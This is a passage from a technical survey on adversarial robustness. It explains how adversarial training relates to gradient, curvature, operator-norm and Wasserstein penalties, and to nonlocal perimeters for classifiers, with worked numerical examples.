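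The correspondence holds up well in experiments with very small budgets. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) compared networks trained with explicit gradient penalties to networks trained on adversarial examples, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At matching strengths, the two methods gave almost the same gradient sizes, clean accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Across both methods, a network's vulnerability was nearly a function of its average gradient norm alone. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range.

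### Why larger images have larger penalties

Under a fixed maximum-norm budget, the first-order penalty grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs, d. To keep the signal steady from layer to layer, standard initialisation gives the weights of a unit with d inputs a variance proportional to 1/d. Each weight is then about 1/√d in size, so the d absolute values add up to about √d. An image with four times as many pixels therefore has about twice the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that a linear model's vulnerability grows in proportion to d, because d small effects add up. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by accounting for how typical weights shrink as d grows.

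The Euclidean length of the gradient does not grow with d in this way. But if each pixel may still change by the same amount, the equivalent Euclidean budget grows with √d, so the penalty still grows at the same rate.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this growth for randomly initialised networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, which have connections that skip layers. Training changes the weights, so the proof doesn't apply to trained networks. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a network at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of absolute gradients on held-out images still grew with √d. As they made adversarial training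 stronger, the growth weakened and eventually disappeared. Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the images themselves are unlikely to be the cause of the growth.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead keeps the images at one size and confines the perturbation to a subspace. To first order, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of ε can then raise the loss by ε times the length of the gradient's projection onto that subspace. For a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the projection is typically about a tenth as long as the gradient, so the adversary needs about ten times the budget for the same effect.

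### A kink within the budget

The small-budget formula can miss the penalty entirely. Suppose the loss is flat from x to a kink 0.05 away, then rises with slope 10. An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can move 0.05 past the kink, so the true penalty is 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the gradient at x is zero. With a budget of 0.05 or less, the formula is exact. Whether a budget is small enough for the formula therefore depends on the distance from x to the nearest sharp bend in the loss.

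The error bound does not apply here because the gradient jumps at the kink, so no finite L exists. ReLU networks have many kinks because their outputs are piecewise linear functions of the input. Rounding off the kink makes L finite, but the bound can still be loose. If the slope rises from 0 to 10 over a distance of 0.01, L is 1,000 and the bound allows an error of 5, about ten times the actual error.

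Training on a gradient penalty may encourage this shape, because the penalty is small if the function is flat exactly at the training points, however steep it is nearby. Seck and colleagues consider it ineffective to penalise the gradient only at the training points, and also penalise it at a one-step adversarial example near each one. In the kink example, the slope at distance 0.1 is 10, so the extra penalty would detect the rise if the attack moved the input towards it. But if the gradient at x is exactly zero, a one-step attack has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged.

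The failure also occurs in real networks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. The one-step attack, which uses only the gradient at x, reduced the network's accuracy to 38.0%, while 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.2%. If the loss had been linear within the budget, the extra steps could not have raised it higher. After additional training on adversarial examples, the two accuracies were 61.0% and 56.9%, a much smaller gap. The budget was about three times that in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' test, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

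### Curvature

The next term of the Taylor expansion involves the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the sharpest upward bend in any direction, and suppose it is not negative. If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is at most ε, the last term is at most ½νε², so the penalty in this quadratic approximation is at most ε‖g‖₂ + ½νε².

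Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues work with the reverse quantity, the distance an adversary must travel to raise the loss by a given amount c, enough to cause a mistake. In the quadratic approximation this distance is at least the s that solves ‖g‖₂s + ½νs² = c, which is

s = (‖g‖₂/ν) (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, the distance s is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 1/3 when ν = 12. Two networks with the same loss and gradient at x can therefore have lower bounds that differ by a factor of three.

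Their upper bound on the distance has the same form, with ‖g‖₂ replaced by the component of g along the direction of sharpest bending. The two bounds are equal if the gradient points in that direction. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.43 for the normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. So the bounds are tightest for networks that have already had some adversarial training.

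As a penalty, the paper proposes the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random Gaussian vectors z, so there is no need to compute the whole matrix. A difference of gradients approximates the product:

Hz ≈ [∇ₓℓ(x + hz) − ∇ₓℓ(x)] / h.

The step h has to be finite for a ReLU network, because the Hessian of its outputs is zero everywhere except at the kinks. In the kink example, H is zero at x, but a step of 0.1 towards the kink changes the gradient by 10, which gives an estimated curvature of 100. A step of 0.04 would not reach the kink. To save computation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure curvature along directions where they expect it to be high, rather than random ones.

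Another way to control the error is to build the network so that its curvature has a known limit. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), each layer is a smooth function that cannot increase Euclidean distances. The curvature constant of the whole network is then at most the sum of the layers' constants, and this sum is easy to compute. Together with the curvature of the loss itself, this bound gives a finite L. The bound does not cover plain ReLU layers, because they have no finite curvature constant.

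### Measuring the departure from linearity

It is also possible to measure the error of the linear approximation directly, without going through second derivatives. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

γ(ε, x) = sup |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|, with the supremum over all δ within the budget.

For every allowed perturbation, the change in the loss is at most |g·δ| + γ, so the true penalty at x lies within γ of the first-order penalty ε‖g‖_*. In the kink example, the first-order penalty is 0 and γ is 0.5, so the upper limit is 0.5, which equals the true penalty. The quantity γ never exceeds Lε²/2, and it stays finite even at kinks where L is infinite.

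The drawback is that γ also contains a supremum, so computing it still requires a search over perturbations. Qin and colleagues add λγ + μ|g·δ| to the clean loss, where δ is the perturbation that violates linearity the most. They find δ with a few gradient steps, fewer than adversarial training needs for comparable robustness.

They also measured γ in CIFAR-10 networks trained adversarially with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. γ was on the order of 10 when the training search used only one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3, so an error of 10 makes the linear prediction worthless. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned loss surfaces so convoluted that short gradient searches failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

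The small-budget formula therefore describes adversarial training poorly when the training attacks are too weak. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty on the same departure from linearity to prevent "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on attacks that take little compute suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

### Operator norms

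A ReLU network is exactly linear within a region where the same ReLU units are active: f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ. The Jacobian matrix J holds the slope of every output with respect to every input coordinate. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) use this linearity in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* to derive an equivalence between adversarial training and operator norm regularization that is exact at a positive perturbation budget.

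The adversary in the theorem tries to change the network's logits, the raw scores for the classes, as much as possible. The training loss is the clean loss plus a multiple of this change. If every allowed perturbation stays inside one linear region, the largest possible change is ε times an operator norm of the Jacobian J, the most that J can stretch a perturbation relative to its size. When both inputs and outputs use the Euclidean norm, this operator norm is the largest singular value of J.

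The proof compares PGD with the power method, which finds the largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then by J's transpose, and rescaling. PGD does the same multiplications in its forward and backward passes through the network. As its step size goes to infinity, the two updates become identical. Roth and colleagues prove this when the input and output norms are each the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean norm or the maximum norm. For some combinations, including maximum-norm attacks with Euclidean outputs, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so the equivalence doesn't guarantee that either algorithm finds the true maximum.

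Penalising an operator norm is generally stricter than penalising the input gradient of the loss. Suppose J stretches one input direction by a factor of 3 and another by 1, and the loss at x depends only on the output that the second direction moves, with slope 1. The input gradient then has length 1, although a perturbation in the first direction would change the outputs three times as much. Because the loss is a nonlinear function of the outputs, its gradient can turn towards the first direction after an attack has taken a step or two. Roth and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why gradient penalties and one-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks.

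Requiring all perturbations to stay in one linear region is strict, because a network with many units has many kinks. In practice, J only needs to stay roughly constant. Roth and colleagues found that it did so in adversarially trained networks for perturbations within the budget used in training, while normally trained networks were much less linear. Their penalty uses J only at the data points, so it differs from a limit on the network's slope at every possible input.

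### Bounds for smooth networks

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, combine the gradient with a limit on the linear approximation's error to bound the adversary's success. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed its straight-line prediction within a distance ε of any input. If the model is always right when the loss is below ℓ₀, no perturbation smaller than ε can cause a mistake at x as long as

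ε‖g‖_* + ω(ε) ≤ ℓ₀ − ℓ(x).

Robustness therefore requires a small gradient, a clean loss well below the threshold, and a small ω. For a real network, Finlay and Oberman estimate ω from samples, so the result is a heuristic measure rather than a guarantee.

They also consider an adversary with no fixed budget, who may choose any δ but pays ‖δ‖²/(2τ) for it. If the upward curvature of the loss is at most C, a perturbation of size s gains at most s‖g‖_* + ½Cs² − s²/(2τ). Maximising over s gives an upper bound of

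(λ/2)‖g‖_*², with λ = τ/(1 − τC), provided that τ < 1/C.

This justifies penalising the squared gradient norm, as Drucker and LeCun did, according to Finlay and Oberman. Curvature increases the coefficient λ. With τ = 0.1 and C = 5, λ is 0.2, twice its value for a linear loss. Finlay and Oberman tune λ to avoid computing C. But C depends on the weights, so a fixed λ gives a valid bound throughout training only if the curvature stays below a fixed limit.

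García Trillos and García Trillos (2021), in *On the regularized risk of distributionally robust learning over deep neural networks*, assume that the training data lie in a bounded region and that the loss is twice differentiable in the input, with second derivatives bounded by the same constant for all admissible weights. The differentiability requirement excludes plain ReLU networks. Under these conditions, the robust risk equals the clean risk plus ε times the average gradient norm, with an error of at most Cε², where C is the same for all admissible weights.

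The common constant matters because training changes the weights, and could otherwise lower the first-order objective by moving to weights with extreme curvature, where the formula is wrong. With a common constant, the minimum values of the two objectives differ by at most a constant times ε², and weights that minimise one objective come that close to minimising the other. The theorem does not imply that the two sets of weights, or the functions they define, are similar.

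García Trillos and García Trillos also work out second-order penalties for Euclidean budgets, though these are motivated approximations rather than theorems. If the gradient is large compared with ε, the worst perturbation points roughly along it, and the penalty on one point is about

ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε² gᵀHg/‖g‖₂².

If the gradient is negligible, the adversary instead moves in the direction where the loss curves upward most sharply, and the penalty is about ½ε² max(ν, 0). Downward curvature does not count because the adversary gains nothing from it, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' sum of squared eigenvalues penalises both upward and downward curvature. They consider an explicit formula difficult to obtain for situations between this case and the previous one.

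Both second-order expressions are exact for linear regression. The Hessian of the squared loss is 2wwᵀ, so the quadratic term in both is ε²‖w‖₂², the ridge term found earlier. At a point that the model fits perfectly, the gradient is zero, so this term is the whole penalty.

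## What if the adversary may shift the whole data distribution?

Most of the penalties so far come from an adversary with the same limit ε on every input. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead limits the change to the data as a whole. The adversary may replace the data distribution with any distribution close enough to it, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst of these. The adversary can then change a few examples a lot and leave the rest alone.

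The penalty depends on how we measure closeness between distributions. A φ-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points, so the adversary can only reweight the training examples. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, note that this penalizes the variance of the loss, to first order. The Wasserstein distance measures how far examples move, so it allows the adversary to move them, which leads to a penalty on the slope.

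### Transport distance

Moving probability mass from place to place can turn one distribution into another. Each way of moving the mass can be scored by raising the distance that each bit of mass travels to the power p, averaging over all the mass, and taking the p-th root. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the smallest score that any way of moving the mass can achieve. For order infinity, the score is the largest distance that any mass travels.

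Suppose a dataset has 100 well-separated examples and the adversary moves one of them by a distance of 1. The distance between the old and new datasets is then 0.01 in order 1, 0.1 in order 2 and 1 in order infinity. The distance never falls as the order rises, so for a given ε, a lower order allows the adversary at least as many distributions and makes the penalty at least as large.

Setting the distance between pairs with different answers to infinity keeps the answers y fixed. The rest of this section uses this convention unless otherwise noted.

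At order infinity, the adversary is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, so adversarial training is a special case of DRO. No mass may move further than ε, so the adversary does best by moving each example to the point within ε where the loss is highest. It could also split an example and send the parts to different points, but the average loss over the parts cannot exceed that highest loss.

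### How the order determines the penalty

At a finite order, the examples share one budget, so the adversary spends more of it where the loss is steep. Let gᵢ be the size of the input gradient at example i, measured in the dual norm, and let tᵢ be the distance the adversary moves that example. For small moves the loss there rises by about gᵢtᵢ. The adversary therefore maximises the average of gᵢtᵢ while keeping (average of tᵢᵖ)^(1/p) at or below ε. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, gives the maximum:

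P_ε ≈ ε × (average of gᵢ^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The quantity multiplying ε is the L^q norm of the gradient size. For finite p above 1, the adversary reaches the maximum by making tᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). With three examples whose gradient sizes are 1, 1 and 4, and ε = 0.1, the results are:

| Order p | q | Slope penalised | Distances moved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | 1 | average | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
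| 2 | 2 | root mean square | 0.041, 0.041, 0.163 | 0.245 |
| 1 | infinity | largest | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.4 |

These figures assume that the loss stays linear over the distances moved. The last one also assumes that no slope elsewhere exceeds 4, because at order 1 the adversary can gain by moving a little mass far from the data. Suppose the loss is 100 higher at a point 10 away from the first example, an average slope of 10. Each example carries a third of the mass, so moving 3% of the first example to that point uses ⅓ × 0.03 × 10 = 0.1, the entire budget, and raises the expected loss by ⅓ × 0.03 × 100 = 1. At order 2 the budget applies to squared distance, so the adversary can move only 0.0001 of the total mass that far, which raises the expected loss by 0.01. This increase is proportional to ε², so it hardly matters when ε is small.

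If the loss grows faster than the p-th power of distance, the worst case is infinite. Order 1 therefore can't be used for linear regression with squared loss. An adversary who moves a fraction ε/D of the mass a distance D raises the expected loss by roughly εD‖w‖_*², which grows without limit as D increases.

We can also choose how to measure the distance between inputs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2022) extends the theory from norms to much more general distances. For example, if the data lie on a sphere and the adversary must stay on it, only the part of the gradient along the surface matters. The distance between two images can itself be a transport distance, which measures how far the brightness of one image must move to produce the other.

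### How accurate the formula is

For smooth losses and orders p above 1, Gao and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most a constant times ε² if p is 2 or more, and a constant times εᵖ if p is between 1 and 2. At finite orders, they shrink the budget in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows, which limits how far the adversary can move any one example. This condition is unnecessary at order infinity because the budget already limits how far each example can move.

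The error really can be larger when the order is below 2. If the loss is z^1.5 for z ≥ 0 and all the data sit at z = 0, the slope there is zero, so the formula gives no penalty. The true penalty at order 1.5 is ε^1.5. For ε = 0.01 that is 0.001, ten times ε².

The 2022 paper also covers losses with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. At a single example, a kink within the budget can make the formula badly wrong, as the previous section showed. Averaged over the data, the error is smaller if few examples lie near a kink. For instance, the data might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a loss that rises with slope 10 until z = 0.1 and stays at 1 from there on. With order infinity and ε = 0.02, the formula gives 0.02 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02. But examples between 0.08 and 0.1 reach the flat part before moving the full 0.02, so the true penalty is 0.018. Halving the budget cuts the error from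 0.002 to 0.0005. The error is proportional to ε² because both the share of affected examples and their average error are proportional to ε.

This argument requires that the data distribution not concentrate near the kinks, and a network can have many kinks. For a two-layer network with leaky ReLU units, whose slope on negative inputs is small rather than zero, the bound on the error at order 2 grows with the number of inputs and the number of hidden units. The formula may therefore be accurate for a large network only when the budget is very small.

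### Order 1 and the Lipschitz constant

At order 1, the penalty cannot exceed ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss, because moving mass raises the loss by at most that constant times the distance moved. Whether the penalty reaches this bound depends on the shape of the loss and the space in which the adversary can move mass.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which it does not. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the adversary cannot leave this interval. The loss is zero up to z = 1 − 1/θ and then curves upward as (θz − θ + 1)², reaching 1 at z = 1, where its slope has its largest value, 2θ. The worst distribution moves every input above 1 − √(2ε) to 1. With ε = 0.02, that is everything above 0.8, and their formula gives:

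| θ | ε × largest slope | True penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.193 |

The value 2 is impossible, because the loss never exceeds 1. The slope of 100 exists only near z = 1, where there is little data to move and no room to move it. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions, because a small neighbourhood of the steepest point contains an even smaller share of the data. The paper proves a weaker general result for order 1. If enough examples have a slope of at least a fraction η of the Lipschitz constant, the penalty lies, up to small corrections, between η times the bound and the bound itself.

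The penalty equals exactly ε times the Lipschitz constant, at every budget, if the input space is unbounded and the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate in some direction far from the data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved such an equivalence for convex losses, and Gao and colleagues later dropped the convexity requirement. In the worst case, the adversary moves a tiny fraction of one example's probability mass extremely far away.

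For linear classifiers with the hinge or logistic loss, the Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖_*, so the order-1 penalty is exactly ε‖w‖_*. Like weight decay, it does not shrink as the margins grow. Xu and colleagues' shared-budget result for support vector machines has the same form but requires that the data not be separable. Letting the adversary split examples removes that requirement. In the earlier example with margins 2 and 3 and c‖w‖_* = 1, the adversary had to move whole examples and could not increase the hinge loss. If ‖w‖_* is 1, an adversary who can split examples can use the same budget to move 1% of the first example a distance of 100. This lowers the margin of that part to −98, where the hinge loss is 99, so the total loss rises by 0.99. Moving smaller fractions further brings the increase arbitrarily close to 1.

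This adversary is hard to take literally for images, because pixel values have a fixed range. With bounded inputs, the penalty is still at most ε‖w‖_*, but it can be much lower. The order-1 result seems more useful for explaining norm penalties than for describing a plausible attack.

The penalty also changes if the adversary can alter the answers, y. In regression with absolute error, suppose a change in y counts towards the distance just as a change in x does. Gao and colleagues show that the order-1 penalty is then ε times the larger of ‖w‖_* and 1. Once ‖w‖_* falls below 1, shrinking the weights further doesn't reduce the penalty, because changing y is then the more effective attack.

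### The square-root lasso

Linear regression with squared loss has an exact formula at order 2. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove that the smallest worst-case risk over all w is the minimum of

(√MSE + √δ‖w‖_*)²,

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data and δ limits the average squared distance that the mass travels. In terms of the order-2 distance, the budget is ε = √δ. Squaring does not change which w is best, so training against this adversary minimises √MSE + ε‖w‖_*. If the maximum norm measures the moves, this is the square-root lasso.

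The formula can be derived from the residuals. Moving example i by tᵢ in the worst direction increases its absolute residual from |rᵢ| to |rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖_*. The root mean square of the moves is at most ε, so by the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the new residuals is at most √MSE + ε‖w‖_*. The adversary reaches this bound by making every tᵢ proportional to |rᵢ|, so the examples that the model already fits worst move the furthest.

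Expanding the square shows how close this is to ordinary adversarial training:

| Adversary | Penalty with squared loss |
|---|---|
| Order infinity | 2ε × (mean absolute residual) × ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*² |
| Order 2 | 2ε × (root mean square residual) × ‖w‖_* + ε²‖w‖_*² |

The first terms are ε times the average slope and ε times the root mean square slope, as in the general formula, and the ε² term is the same for both. If all the residuals have the same size, the two penalties are equal. With residuals of 3 and 0, ε = 1 and ‖w‖_* = 1, the worst-case mean squared error is 8.5 at order infinity and about 9.74 at order 2. The second figure matches the result for the adversary who may change a whole column of the data matrix. In that case the residual vector had length 3 + √2, and half the square of that length is about 9.74.

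The transport cost in this theorem has to be the squared distance, as it is in the original theorem. Bungert and colleagues quote the identity with the plain distance instead, including in the published version of their paper. With that cost, the budget would be order-1, and the worst-case squared loss would be infinite for every nonzero w, as shown above. The paper containing the original theorem uses the plain distance in a separate theorem on logistic regression and support vector machines, where the coefficient of the norm is δ instead of √δ.

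Blanchet and colleagues see an advantage in letting the adversary shift the distribution rather than perturb the data matrix directly. The distance between the training data and the true distribution shrinks as the sample grows, which gives a statistical basis for choosing the adversary's budget.

Exact formulas of this kind are known mostly for particular types of Wasserstein ball and particular forms of expected loss, according to *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*. Researchers have continued to look for penalties that are practical to compute, for example in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024). The exact results above offer little practical help for deep networks, because even when the penalty is a Lipschitz constant,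 that constant is hard to compute.

### Charging the adversary for each move

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give up the fixed budget. Their adversary, like Finlay and Oberman's, may move an example any distance but pays for the move, here at a price γ. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, training minimises the average of

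sup [ ℓ(x + δ) − γ‖δ‖₂² ], with the supremum over all δ.

For the order-2 problem with a fixed budget, a duality theorem shows that the worst expected loss within distance ε equals γε² plus the average above, minimized over all γ ≥ 0. For the three examples with gradient sizes 1, 1 and 4 and a linear loss, each example moves by gᵢ/(2γ) and gains gᵢ²/(4γ). When ε = 0.1, the minimizing γ is about 12.25. The term γε² and the average gain are then each about 0.1225, so they add up to the same 0.245 as before.

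Penalizing the adversary's moves can make the inner maximum easy to find. If the upward curvature of the loss is at most C, subtracting γ‖δ‖₂² leaves a function with curvature of at most C − 2γ. When γ is greater than C/2, this function is strongly concave, so gradient ascent will find its single peak. PGD on a fixed budget has no such guarantee. Finlay and Oberman's condition τ < 1/C is the same requirement, with γ = 1/(2τ).

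A large penalty γ keeps the adversary's moves small, so the guarantee covers only a limited amount of robustness. In the example, a γ of 12.25 is large enough only if the curvature stays below 24.5. A more sharply curved loss would need a larger γ, and the model would then train against smaller moves. ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound C, so the guarantee requires smooth activation functions. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sinha and colleagues chose the relaxation because they considered the problem intractable for an arbitrary fixed budget. According to the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the method achieves a moderate level of robustness with little overhead if the loss is smooth.

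The relaxation also yields a certificate, which is an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. A PGD attack gives only a lower bound. For any fixed γ and every ε, duality implies that the worst expected loss within distance ε is at most γε² plus the average penalised loss. Training can compute that average accurately because the inner problem has a single peak. The certificate covers the expected loss over the given data and does not guarantee that the model classifies any particular input correctly.

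## What is penalised when the classifier may be any region of the input space?

Most of the penalties so far measure a slope. A classifier that outputs only a label has no useful slope, because its output is constant except where it jumps from one label to another. Suppose the hypothesis class contains every such classifier with two labels. Each one corresponds to a region A of the input space, with label 1 inside A and label 0 outside, where A must be measurable so that it has a probability. Under the 0–1 loss, the robustness penalty of A is a kind of boundary length.

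### The perimeter identity

Let ρ₀(S) be the probability that an input belongs to class 0 and lies in the region S, and let ρ₁(S) be the same for class 1. The classifier is wrong on class-0 inputs inside A and on class-1 inputs outside it, so

clean risk = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(Aᶜ),

where Aᶜ is everything outside A. Suppose an adversary can move each input by less than ε, and write A^ε for the set of all points less than ε away from A, including A itself. The adversary can cause an error on every class-0 input in A^ε and on every class-1 input in (Aᶜ)^ε. Therefore

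robust risk = ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁((Aᶜ)^ε).

The set A^ε is A plus a strip just outside it, and (Aᶜ)^ε is Aᶜ plus a strip just inside A. Subtracting the clean risk leaves only the two strips:

robust risk = clean risk + ε Per_ε(A), where Per_ε(A) = [ρ₀(outer strip) + ρ₁(inner strip)] / ε.

Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a nonlocal perimeter. The mass of a strip of width ε is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data there, so dividing by ε gives something like a length. Per_ε is nonlocal because it depends on points up to ε away from the boundary. Unlike the gradient formula for neural networks, the identity is exact at every budget. It holds for any way of measuring distance and for any data distribution, including a finite training set.

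The strips contain only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so a region and its complement can have different perimeters even though they share a boundary. Suppose class 1 lies to the left of 0 on a line and class 0 to the right. If A, the region labelled 1, is the left half, every input is labelled correctly and the adversary can attack inputs on both sides of 0. If A is the right half, the perimeter is zero because every input is already misclassified.

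### An example on a line

Suppose the two classes are equally common, class 0 is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and class 1 is spread evenly from 1 to 3. Each class then has a probability of 1/4 per unit of length. Between 1 and 2 the classes are equally likely, so the label a classifier gives there doesn't affect the clean risk. Every region that includes the inputs above 2 and excludes those below 1 is a Bayes classifier, with a clean risk of 0.25.

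With ε = 0.1, a boundary point between 1.1 and 1.9 exposes a strip of class 0 on one side and a strip of class 1 on the other. Each strip has probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, so each boundary point adds 0.05 to the penalty.

| Region labelled 1 | Boundary points | Clean risk | Penalty | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, ∞) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| (1.1, 1.4) ∪ (1.7, ∞) | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
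| (0.9, ∞) | 1 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.30 |

No region has a robust risk below 0.30, because the adversary can move all of class 0 to the right by almost 0.1 and all of class 1 to the left by almost 0.1, whatever the classifier is. The classes then overlap over a length of almost 1.2 instead of 1, and any classifier makes errors there at a rate of 1/4 per unit of length. Within the range of the data, the regions that reach 0.30 are exactly those with a single threshold from 0.9 to 2.1. Thresholds below 1 or above 2 do not give Bayes classifiers, but their smaller penalty offsets their higher clean risk.

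### Convexity

The perimeter is submodular, which means that for any two regions A and B

Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

For example, the regions (1.1, 1.5] and (1.5, ∞) have penalties of 0.10 and 0.05. Joining them removes the boundary they share, so their union has only one boundary point and a penalty of 0.05. Their intersection is empty and has no penalty.

A point is within ε of A ∪ B exactly when it is within ε of A or of B. If it is within ε of A ∩ B, it is within ε of both. So the class-0 masses of (A ∪ B)^ε and (A ∩ B)^ε sum to at most those of A^ε and B^ε. The same argument applied to the complements covers class 1. The clean risks of A ∪ B and A ∩ B have the same sum as those of A and B, so subtracting them proves the inequality for the perimeter.

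Submodularity matters because it leads to a convex problem. The regions themselves do not form a convex set, since the average of two functions with values 0 and 1 can take the value ½. So allow a function u(x) with any values between 0 and 1, and use the absolute loss |u(x) − y|. The robustness penalty is then ε times a nonlocal total variation:

ε TV_ε(u) = ∫ [sup u − u(x)] dρ₀(x) + ∫ [u(x) − inf u] dρ₁(x),

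where the supremum and infimum run over all points less than ε from x. If u is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, this is the perimeter penalty again.

The coarea formula connects the two quantities:

TV_ε(u) = ∫ Per_ε({u ≥ t}) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The level set {u ≥ t} contains the points where u is at least t. For a class-0 input x, the difference sup u − u(x) is the length of the range of t for which x lies outside the level set but less than ε from it. Integrating over x and t in either order gives the formula. In the interval example, a function that jumps from 0 to ½ at 1.2 and from ½ to 1 at 1.7 has the level sets (1.2, ∞) and (1.7, ∞), up to their end points. Each has a penalty of 0.05, so the function's penalty is 0.05, the same as for a single jump from 0 to 1.

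The clean risk of u is also an average over its level sets, so the whole objective, E|u(x) − y| + ε TV_ε(u), is the average robust risk of the regions {u ≥ t}. This average cannot be below the lowest robust risk of any region, so allowing intermediate values does not lower the minimum. If u attains the minimum, so does almost every level set, and cutting u at almost any level therefore solves the original problem. Because the problem in u is also convex, Bungert and colleagues call it an exact convex relaxation.

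Researchers in image processing have long studied objectives of this form. When the two classes do not overlap, the clean risk is the probability that an input falls where A differs from the true region. Minimising this risk plus a perimeter resembles removing specks and smoothing outlines in a noisy black-and-white picture. The objective is convex in u, but this convexity does not carry over to the weights of a neural network that represents u.

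### Do optimal regions exist?

A minimum over all regions might not exist. A sequence of regions with ever lower risk could have ever finer stripes, so that its limit is a function with values between 0 and 1 rather than a region. The relaxation solves this problem because it allows this limit as a choice of u, and almost every level set of the limit is an optimal region.

Adding one isolated point to A usually leaves the clean risk unchanged, but it lets the adversary attack every class-0 input within ε of that point. Bungert and colleagues therefore treat regions that differ only by a set of measure zero as equivalent, and show how to choose an equivalent region without such points. Their existence theorem covers finite samples and distributions with a density, among others. They let the adversary move inputs by less than ε, because A^ε is then open and so has a well-defined probability.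 Awasthi and co-authors had already proved existence for perturbations of size at most ε, which requires a larger family of measurable sets.

Optimal regions need not be unique, but submodularity gives them some order. If A and B are both optimal, the risks of A ∪ B and A ∩ B add up to at most twice the minimum, so both are optimal as well. Repeated unions lead to a largest optimal region and repeated intersections to a smallest one, again ignoring sets of measure zero. In the interval example, within the range of the data, these are the regions with thresholds 0.9 and 2.1. (In Euclidean space, at least one optimal region also has a smooth boundary.)

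A region between the smallest and largest optimal regions is not always optimal. For example, (1.1, 1.4) ∪ (1.7, ∞) lies between them and has a robust risk of 0.40. In another example from the same paper, four data points sit at the corners of a square with side 2ε, and opposite corners have the same label. The adversary can move each point by less than ε, so each point stays within a disc around its original position, and the four discs do not overlap. Any region that contains the two class-1 discs and avoids the two class-0 discs has zero robust risk, so every region between the smallest and the largest is optimal in this example.

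### What remains as the budget shrinks

As ε goes to zero, the outer strip's class-0 mass divided by ε approaches the density of class 0 along the boundary, and the inner strip does the same for class 1. For continuous densities, the limiting perimeter is therefore

∫ (ρ₀ + ρ₁) over the boundary of A,

with ρ₀ and ρ₁ now standing for the densities. This is ordinary boundary length weighted by how much data lies there. In the interval example the densities at the boundary are 1/4 each, which gives 0.5 per boundary point, or 0.05 when multiplied by ε = 0.1.

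The optimal regions change with ε, so proving that the perimeter converges for each fixed region would not show that the optimal regions converge. Bungert and Stinson (2024) prove a stronger property, Gamma-convergence, in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*. For every sequence of regions approaching A, the lower limit of the perimeters must be at least the limiting value for A, and for some such sequence the perimeters must converge to that value.

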